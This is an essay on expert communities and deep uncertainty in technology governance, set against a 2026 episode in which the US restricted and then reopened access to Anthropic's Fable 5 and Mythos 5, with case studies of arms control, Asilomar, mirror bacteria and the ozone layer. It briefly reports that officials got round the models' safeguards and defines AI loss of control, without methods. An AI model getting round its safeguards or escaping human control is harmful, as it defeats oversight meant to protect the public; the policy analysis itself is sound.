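# Expert communities and expert consensus in governing technology under deep uncertainty: the case of AI

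## What epistemic communities and deep uncertainty are

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, ways of judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to such networks when they do not understand a technical problem well enough to know what they want. Political scientists have studied these networks since the early 1990s, most often in environmental policy but also in arms control, banking, trade and public health. Deep uncertainty is a term from policy analysis for situations in which people must make a decision but do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. An epistemic community offers governments an agreed account of a problem, but under deep uncertainty there may be no such account, or there may be several.

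Artificial intelligence now puts governments in this position. General-purpose AI means models that people can use for many tasks, such as programming, translation and research. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. On 9 June 2026 one frontier developer, the American company Anthropic, released two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later it received a letter, issued under US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic had no way to filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

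Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest AI models (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By 15 June, many cybersecurity experts were pressing the government to lift the restrictions (Poireault 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*), arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic agreed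 to add safeguards.

Both camps may have had their facts right, since a safeguard can fail and defenders can lose a useful tool when a government reacts to the failure. The Commerce Department lacked an agreed account of what would follow from each choice, and measurements of the models could not supply one. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours finishes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. An official who knows a model's time horizon still does not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the model. By October the United States had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes as licensing in all but name, so officials can expect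 to face the same choice they faced in June with each new model.

### Haas's definition

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. Four things unite them. They share values that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs, drawn from their study of the problem, about which policies lead to which results. They also share criteria of their own for deciding what counts as knowledge in the field, and a policy aim, which is a set of problems to which they direct their competence, presumably because they think human welfare will gain from it.

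The definition is narrower than it looks, which becomes clear from the groups that Haas leaves out. Economists are a profession. They have methods and many causal beliefs in common but no common political values, so economists as a whole do not qualify, although a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, may. His other examples come from the management of whaling. The managers of the whaling industry were a lobby: a material interest united them, and they had no need of a common theory of whale populations. The environmentalists ran a campaign, and what united them was a conviction about how people ought to treat whales. Only the cetologists, the biologists who study whales, combined a policy aim with a body of causal knowledge that they tested by their own standards, and Haas counts them as the epistemic community. (He also excludes government agencies, on the ground that they work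 largely to preserve their missions and budgets.)

The difference between an epistemic community and a lobby should show when the evidence turns against the group. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermine their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. But his own article gives a reason to doubt that real groups meet this demanding standard. He writes that members' institutional ties and informal networks give them moral support, strengthen their commitments and inhibit them from recanting. These two claims seem to be in tension, because the close ties that make a group effective in politics also make it harder for members to change their minds.

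Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the literature, counted 638 works that cited Haas's article. She found that most of those that used the term applied it to any group of experts who advise on policy, and that few studies established the four shared elements. Haas had described how to establish them, by looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the drafters of background reports, reading those people's early publications and testimony, and comparing the variables and equations in their models. The security specialists of June 2026 are a doubtful case by that standard. They shared a policy aim and at least one causal belief, that restricted access hurts defence, but this does not show that they shared tests of validity.

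### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas explains the influence of such groups by a causal chain with three links, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

The chain begins when leaders discover that they do not understand a problem, often because a crisis has made their usual responses inadequate. They need a description of the physical or social process involved and of what is likely to happen if they intervene, rather than raw data or guesses about other governments' intentions. This uncertainty also weakens the ordinary forces of politics, because leaders who cannot tell how a policy will turn out cannot easily tell which allies it will win them or whether it will keep them in office. The standard procedures of their ministries may also stop working. These conditions give people who can explain the problem more room to influence policy.

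Experts then interpret the problem. They explain causes and effects, trace links to other issues, and help a government work out its own interests, which it may not have known. Much of their influence comes from ruling out options as unworkable, which can shape a decision that formally remains with politicians. Haas is clear that this advice is never a neutral account of the facts, since advisers bring their own view of the world to it.

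The community then becomes institutionalised as its members take up posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their view of the problem becomes part of how those bodies work, and it can outlast the crisis that brought the experts in. Governments in other countries may also adopt it. The community tends to stay in place until a new crisis casts doubt on its advice.

Haas acknowledges that leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. Even then, the experts sometimes steer policy in a direction the politicians did not intend. The distribution of power between states also limits what any group of advisers can achieve. Researchers went on to study the conditions under which experts overcome these obstacles.

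The events of 2026 fit the chain only loosely. The Commerce Department acted before the outside specialists publicly offered their interpretation. Institutionalisation was hard to assess because the government had not published its licensing framework when Conner wrote in October, and it was unclear even which models it covered. Outsiders therefore could not tell whose account of the danger the framework was based on, or whether it was based on an expert account at all.

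### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too unlike others. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

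Motor insurance deals with risk in Knight's sense. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a 5 per cent chance of one claim of $4,000 in a year. The insurer should expect 5,000 claims, costing $20 million, or $200 per driver. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will have a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69, which is 1.4 per cent of the expected number. The insurer cannot predict which drivers will crash, but it hardly needs to. Knight argues that a business that knows the probabilities can convert its losses into a fixed cost.

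Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. There are no past catastrophic cases from which to estimate a frequency. Even a long record of safe operation would come from a different population of systems, because those that might cause a catastrophe would be more capable than any for which data exist. An insurer can also offset one bad year with many good ones, but a society may have no later years in which to recover from a loss this large.

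Knight did not think the distinction between risk and uncertainty was absolute. People regularly form opinions about unique events and express them as odds. He argued that for someone facing a single decision alone, it makes no practical difference whether those odds rest on statistics or judgement. This is the root of the standing objection that people can always name a probability, and do so implicitly whenever they must act.

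The objection loses much of its force when many parties have to decide together. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy and gave it a definition of their own. Uncertainty is deep, on their account, when analysts lack knowledge of at least one of the following, or when the people who share the decision disagree about it:

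- the models that describe how the variables in a system interact;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

Knight's uncertainty concerns missing probabilities. The RAND definition also covers disputes about mechanisms and values, and it includes disagreement between people as part of the problem. In June 2026, probabilities, mechanisms and values were all open to dispute. People could disagree about how access affects the balance between attack and defence, which is a question about mechanisms, and about the probability that a bypassed safeguard leads to a serious attack. They could also disagree about how much weight to give the security of foreign users against that of the United States. That is a question of values, which no test of an AI model can settle.

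Lempert and colleagues grant that an individual may become confident in some set of probabilities, but they doubt that such numbers can support a public decision. Experts regularly underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and interested parties can choose the estimates that favour the policy they already want. Lempert and colleagues suggest that evidence might still bring reasonable people to agree on a physical parameter, such as the sensitivity of the climate to greenhouse gases, but not on whether new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper. AI also raises both kinds of question, so it is more accurate to call individual questions deeply uncertain than the whole field. Testers can quickly establish whether a particular trick defeats a particular safeguard, but it is much harder to establish how the wide release of a model will affect the security of hospitals or power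 grids over five years.

The distinction affects how useful expertise is. In an example that the RAND study takes from research on decision-making, an experienced fire chief recognises the type of fire at once and runs through a plan mentally before giving orders. Such judgement works because the new fire resembles old ones, and it can fail quickly in novel conditions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and argues that under deep uncertainty, advice in the form of predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Analysts have developed methods for choosing policies without agreed probabilities, but a government that asks its experts to predict what will happen is not yet using them.

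### What people mean by consensus

Officials and journalists use "consensus" for at least three things, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

Survey researchers measure how opinion is distributed in a defined population by asking a stated question and counting the answers. If 70 per cent say yes, the results also show the other 30 per cent. Critics can examine the wording of the question, the choice of population and the number of people who did not reply.

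In a negotiated text, authors or government delegates bargain over sentences until no one objects. The result has authority because every participant accepted it. But readers cannot see how far apart the participants were at the start, and a vague phrase may mark a point on which they gave up trying to agree.

The signatories of a signed statement are self-selected, since someone drafts a text and those who agree with it sign. Three hundred signatures might come from a field of four hundred people or of forty thousand, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. The public calls to lift the June 2026 controls come closest to this type. They show that a number of serious specialists opposed the restriction, but not how many others supported it or had no opinion.

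Agreement inside an epistemic community is partly a matter of definition, because anyone who rejected the shared causal beliefs would not count as a member. These groups are also fairly small, so their members can all agree while many others in their profession dissent. Dunlop's case studies concern disputes over growth hormones for livestock and a biotechnology product for raising milk yields. In these disputes, one epistemic community in Europe and another in the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence in contrasting ways, and policymakers on each side used their own experts to justify their own rules.

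Agreement within an epistemic community does not guarantee truth. Haas writes that these communities supply consensual knowledge, which he describes as belief that is accepted but not necessarily correct. One of his examples of science gone wrong is the Soviet school of Trofim Lysenko, whose false doctrines about heredity prevailed in Soviet biology because the state backed them. A claim can also be true while people dispute it. Dunlop cites research by Jeremy Youde on South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" disputed the prevailing and correct scientific account that HIV causes AIDS, and recommended radically different policies.

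Agreement can still be good evidence, but its strength depends on what produced it. Suppose a minister thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If experts would come to agree on such a claim 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, their agreement should raise the minister's estimate that it is true from 50 to 75 per cent. If a common employer, a common method or fear for their careers would have led them to agree 90 per cent of the time either way, the minister has learned nothing about the claim. For the same reason, an expert who speaks against their own interest deserves extra weight. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their findings on the ozone layer even though these ran against their company's immediate economic needs.

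Haas hoped that rival groups would converge over the medium run on a more accurate picture of the world by testing their beliefs against agreed criteria. That takes time, whereas the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within eighteen days.

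## Nuclear arms control and recombinant DNA, 1957 to 1976

No war has been fought in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so officials planning for one in the 1950s had no record to learn from. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders instead based their expectations of nuclear war on causal theories and abstract models supplied by an American epistemic community. Haas, whose definition appeared in the same journal issue, cites the study as a case in which experts influenced later negotiations by framing the problem early.

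### The theory of stable deterrence

The community included strategists, many of them economists and mathematicians at RAND, and physicists who had helped to build nuclear weapons and now advised presidents on them. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out its central idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They feared a war that neither government wanted, in which each struck because it expected the other to strike first. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) explains that the danger came from weapons that could destroy the other side's weapons on the ground. Striking first would bring a great advantage, so each government had a reason not to wait in a crisis. Schelling and Halperin wanted both sides to hide or protect their forces so that they could survive an attack and retaliate. They called the situation stable when, for both sides, the reasons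 against starting a war outweighed the reasons for it.

Arms control theorists concluded that missile defences could encourage both a first strike and an arms race. Suppose two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 90 per cent of the other's force. Without defences, the victim's remaining 100 missiles would get through, which ought to deter any attacker. Now give the attacker 100 interceptors that stop one warhead each. They would make little difference against a full attack of 1,000 warheads, but they would stop this weakened reply completely, and a first strike would begin to look survivable. The victim can restore the old position by fitting two warheads to every missile, so that it can fire back 200 warheads and 100 get through. Both countries have then spent a great deal of money and neither is safer. Theorists called the temptation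 to strike early a problem of crisis stability, and the pressure to build more warheads a problem of arms-race stability.

The people who held this idea brought it into government. Strategists and scientists had spent the summer of 1960 studying arms control in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In January 1961 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from the same circle, became President Kennedy's science adviser. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, hired analysts from RAND, and later that year Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

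Adler describes this process in evolutionary terms. The American government selected the community's ideas from among competing ones and based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on them. The ideas were retained as they became part of how officials thought about the problem, and they then diffused to other countries. Retention, which is close to what Haas calls institutionalisation, matters here because the negotiations did not begin until 1969, under a president of the other party.

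Adler also found that the community was really several factions with common ground against intellectual and political rivals. The factions could be far apart, as the career of the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter shows. His work in the 1950s on the vulnerability of American bombers did much to establish the importance of secure retaliation. Yet in 1969 he defended Safeguard, the Nixon administration's plan for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), while Wiesner and other scientists opposed it. The two sides disagreed about how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack, and they disputed each other's calculations for years. By Haas's definition they should have shared tests of validity, but on this point they plainly did not. They did agree on the purpose of the calculation, since Wohlstetter defended Safeguard as a way to protect the missiles needed for retaliation. That limited agreement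 seems to have been enough to influence the terms of the debate, but not to settle how senators should vote.

### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

Soviet leaders at first saw little wrong with missile defence. When President Johnson and McNamara pressed for limits on it at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that they should limit offensive weapons instead. Five years later his government signed a treaty in which it gave up nationwide missile defence.

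The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs may be part of the explanation. They began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to talk about security. At a conference in India in January 1964, American participants argued against missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) how the head of the Soviet delegation, deeply sceptical in January, became more sympathetic later that year after informal meetings with Americans.

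Those smaller meetings probably mattered more than the conferences. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) studied Pugwash together with a US-Soviet study group that participants first proposed at Pugwash's 1960 Moscow conference. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the group's American side from 1962 until 1975. Kubbig treats the two bodies as an epistemic community and credits them with a major part in getting the Soviet Union to adopt the American scientists' approach to arms control and reverse its position on missile defence. He attributes their success to good timing, lasting networks and a strategy of looking for common interests. But he also calls their debates "trans-scientific", because the technical arguments involved disagreements about which weapons were desirable and what relationship the two countries wanted.

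The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) records that the parties also agreed not to develop sea-based, air-based or space-based systems.

### Ideas against cost and parity

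A simpler explanation for the treaty hardly involves the scientists. Missile defence was expensive and would probably not have worked. The newest American missile, Minuteman III, carried three warheads, so 34 of them could use up a site's 100 interceptors even if every interceptor hit its target. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, and could accept limits without conceding inferiority. Its leaders wanted an agreement to improve relations. If their technical advisers had already told them that defence was hopeless, they could give it up and lose almost nothing, whatever they thought about its effect on stability.

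Events on the American side give this explanation some support. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger at first wanted a limited defence against accidental or small launches, particularly for missile sites on the northern plains, and did not have such sharp restrictions in mind. But Congress was reluctant to pay, and Safeguard survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Scientists had helped to turn senators against the system, though it is hard to separate their influence from the effect of its cost.

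The evidence for Adler's account is stronger for the scientists than for the leaders. Good evidence shows that Americans changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, and that those scientists had access to the top leadership. According to an article in Physics Today, Soviet scientists came to accept the American position and so contributed to the treaty, but a physicists' magazine is not a disinterested source on what physicists achieved. Very little is known about what advice the Soviet leaders received. They began to use the language of stability, which could mean that they believed it or that they knew what the Americans wanted to hear. Soviet negotiators also came to prefer a treaty on missile defence alone, which would be consistent with either accepting the theory of stability or fearing American technology.

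Cost and parity seem to explain why both governments wanted an agreement around 1970, but they explain less about its form. The treaty had no expiry date, so both governments were promising to do without a defence indefinitely. A government that could not afford a defence at the time could instead have kept the option of building one later, if the technology improved. The theory of stability was a reason to give up that option. The scientists therefore probably influenced what the two governments agreed to, but nobody has shown that there would have been no treaty without them.

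It is also unclear which of the experts' ideas governments had adopted. Cameron describes recent histories which argue that Washington used the talks of the 1970s to compete, by limiting the number of Soviet weapons while leaving American strengths in high technology unrestricted. He finds the same pattern in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration kept the vocabulary of strategic stability but applied it selectively, calling new American weapons and missile defences stabilising and heavy Soviet missiles destabilising. Governments can therefore keep using a concept's name after dropping much of its original meaning. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. New START, which had limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Pugwash (2026) lists this as the latest in a series of such losses.

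Several conditions made the arms controllers' problem unusually manageable. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons, and no private company could deploy a missile defence on its own. The advisers included people who had designed the weapons and could judge whether a defence would work. Each side could count the other's silos and large radars by satellite, so the two governments did not have to argue over inspections.

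### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *Escherichia coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread. Berg could not rule out harm, so he postponed the experiment.

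In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most useful version of the technique, also signed, so the delay would hold back their own work. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the delay.

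About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They disagreed sharply at first. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone in a laboratory fell ill. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and most of the participants endorsed it the next morning.

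The participants decided to match the containment to the estimated hazard of each type of experiment. Nobody had measured the hazards, so the estimates rested on judgement, such as the view that genes from animals closely related to humans were more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. They wanted to defer the most dangerous experiments. For the rest, they added a biological barrier to the usual laboratory precautions by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

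The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, EK2, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests of the same property in animals and other realistic settings. Researchers could compensate for a less secure laboratory by using a safer organism. To clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria.

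This scheme let a government act without agreed probabilities and change the rules as it learned more. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions.

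### What the scientists left out

The organisers of Asilomar confined the discussion to laboratory accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The public had no vote. In May 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they were making public policy in private. The following year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The panel, which included a nurse and a nun, let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Lay people had evidently followed the argument and reached a sensible decision.

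Leaving out weapons was harder to justify. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new genetics. Using crippled bacteria protects against accidents but does not stop someone from making a dangerous organism on purpose.

Berg answered the critics in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. He wrote that the agenda was deliberately limited, partly because time was short and partly because the wider uses of genetic engineering were still speculative, whereas the risk to public health was urgent. This defense has some merit, since the participants knew about bacteria and containment and might well have agreed on nothing if they had also tried to settle the ethics of human genetics in the same few days. But it justifies a narrow meeting better than a narrow policy, because governments could have taken up the omitted questions elsewhere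 and mostly did not.

Accounts also differ on why the rules were relaxed. Defenders say scientists were cautious at first and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had defined the hazard narrowly, around one weakened strain, and that competition and commercial interest led to looser controls. The experiments did give reassuring results, and decades of work have produced no known epidemic from recombinant DNA. But the people who judged the evidence wanted to do the research, so their agreement in 1979 that it was safe deserved less weight than their agreement in 1974 to stop.

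Scientists could regulate themselves because only a small number of laboratories could do recombinant DNA work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. The guidelines applied to companies only if they chose to comply. Boyer had co-founded one such company, Genentech, two months before the guidelines came out. Self-regulation worked best while the field was young and publicly funded. AI researchers nevertheless returned to Asilomar for their own conference in 2017.

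### The warning about mirror bacteria

Half a century later, biologists took a similar approach to mirror bacteria, which no one has yet created. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and known organisms build their proteins from only one. A mirror bacterium would consist of the reversed molecules. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create one and supported the call with a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The danger they described arises because immune systems and predators recognise bacteria by molecular shape. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists immune evasion, followed by disease in humans, animals and plants, among the risks.

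As in 1974, some of the people who gave the warning had a stake in the research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that the group believes nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They gave up less than Berg did, because he could have done his experiment. Mirror life is not yet feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, which cites scientists who put it more than ten years away.

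The warning about mirror bacteria is also harder to test than the concerns raised at Asilomar. The biologists of 1975 could test a weakened strain and relax the rules if it proved harmless. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a mirror bacterium, because that would require making one. The case against making one therefore rests on inference from mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immunity. That may be strong enough to justify a ban, given how much could go wrong, but experiments are unlikely to settle the question as directly as they did in the 1970s.

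The response has been quick, considering that the technology does not exist. The scientists who gave the warning began holding meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the National Academies for a workshop. This brought in more experts, although a review requested by the people who gave the warning is less independent than one requested by a sceptic. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two philanthropic funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to fund work to make mirror organisms. Participants at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 largely agreed about the danger of a living mirror microbe but continued to debate what to do about earlier stages of research.

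Those earlier stages are hard to regulate because they have other uses. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones and may make good drugs. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and combining the two lines of work could produce a mirror cell. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. A rule against only the last step would allow most of this research but leave less time to act if someone decided to take that step.

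Policy analysts differ on how far voluntary restraint can go. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct, with commitments by scientists and funders, that could lead to stronger government action. It expects regulation of the enabling technologies to need more discussion. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on legislation and treaties alongside faster measures, because laws and treaties take so long. This approach looks safer, since a code binds only those who accept it, and a private laboratory or a hostile state might not. Any ban would also need a way to check compliance. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, though it would give warning only after someone had made it.

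## Ozone, whaling and the theory of expert influence, 1974 to 2013

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published a warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. Companies sold CFCs for use in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. A month later, Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to defer some of their experiments. Molina and Rowland could not reduce the danger they had identified by asking scientists to pause their research. They had to persuade governments to restrict a product that other people made and profited from.

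### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

CFCs sold well because they react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to have in a kitchen. Molina and Rowland argued that this stability also let them survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

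The second step frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and harming crops.

In 1974 the claim that CFCs destroy ozone rested on a chain of inferences. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all of those ever released were still there, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, based its defence on this lack of observed loss. Grundmann's *The role of expertise in governance processes* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement of June 1975 in which the company promised to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont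 then spent years arguing that no such evidence existed.

American consumers turned away from CFC sprays before there was conclusive proof of harm. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other large firms followed, and by 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols. Congress had meanwhile decided that regulators needed only a reasonable expectation of harm to act. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone had pointed out to Congress that uncertainty did not justify delay, because if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem might be half as big as they predicted but might equally be twice as big.

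For some years the errors seemed to favour industry. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the National Academy of Sciences first predicted an ozone loss of 16 per cent and then, in the early 1980s, reduced its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for further controls, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts.

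Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Scientists had expected a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a century, and no model had predicted anything like a hole.

The discovery of the ozone hole fits poorly with Haas's claim that members of an epistemic community withdraw from the debate when anomalies undermine their causal beliefs. The hole was an anomaly that showed the scientists' models left out something important, yet the scientists' influence grew. This was probably because ozone was disappearing faster than the models predicted, which strengthened the case for the policy that most of these scientists already favoured.

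Scientists took more than two years to explain the hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others suspected changing winds, or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. Governments negotiated during this dispute. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries first proposed a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, which most of them had already restricted at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. It already had such a cap, which left its factories room to grow. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, ran the same control options through their different models and got broadly similar results. This made it harder for a delegation to choose whichever forecast suited it. The delegates left the Antarctic hole out of the formal talks because nobody could yet explain it, but Grundmann concludes that it still influenced them.

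Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs and then halve them by the end of the century, and it provided for regular reviews of the science and the technology. Halving was a political compromise. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Their figure implies that natural processes removed about 15 tonnes for every 100 emitted. If emissions fell by half, chlorine would still accumulate at about 40 per cent of the old rate (35 tonnes instead of 85).

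While the delegates were finishing their work, research aircraft were flying over Antarctica from southern Chile. Their instruments measured a steep rise in chlorine monoxide where ozone fell, a result that a Duke University timeline calls the "smoking gun". Chemists had already proposed that ice particles in polar clouds convert inactive chlorine into reactive forms during the winter, a process missing from the older models. The scientists announced the aircraft findings two weeks after the signing.

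In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a review by more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, by roughly 2 to 3 per cent since 1969. It also concluded that CFCs were probably the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In London in June 1990, 93 countries agreed to phase them out by 2000 and to set up a fund to help poorer countries do so. Edward Parson's *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) places the major changes in scientific understanding after the protocol was adopted. Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFCs while the threat to ozone was still a hypothesis and the Antarctic hole was unexplained, and they agreed to eliminate them once scientists had established the cause.

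### Science, profit and DuPont's change of position

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits this outcome largely to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers. Drawing on official files and more than 35 interviews, he argues that its members gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They sometimes persuaded individuals and sometimes gained control of decision-making channels. He considers their influence on the United States and DuPont their most important achievement, because the choices of the largest producer and its government changed the situation for everyone else.

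His list of members makes this claim harder to test. A chart drawn from his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes the scientists Molina, Rowland, Farman and Robert Watson of NASA, but also Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, and John Negroponte, Benedick's superior at the State Department. If the people who made American policy belonged to the community, it influenced American policy almost by definition. It would be more informative to know how officials who began as outsiders came to share the scientists' view.

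Maxwell and Briscoe give DuPont's profits a much larger role. The aerosol ban had left American manufacturers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but they cost more to make, and no customer would switch while CFCs remained on sale. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont could expect to sell at five to ten times the price of CFCs. Refrigerator makers would not resist much because the coolant was a small part of their costs. The limit could also raise the price of the remaining CFCs by restricting supply. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

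DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998). That rules out a popular variant of this argument, which holds that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith also finds that senior management stayed much the same while the strategy changed, so new leaders do not explain the shift either.

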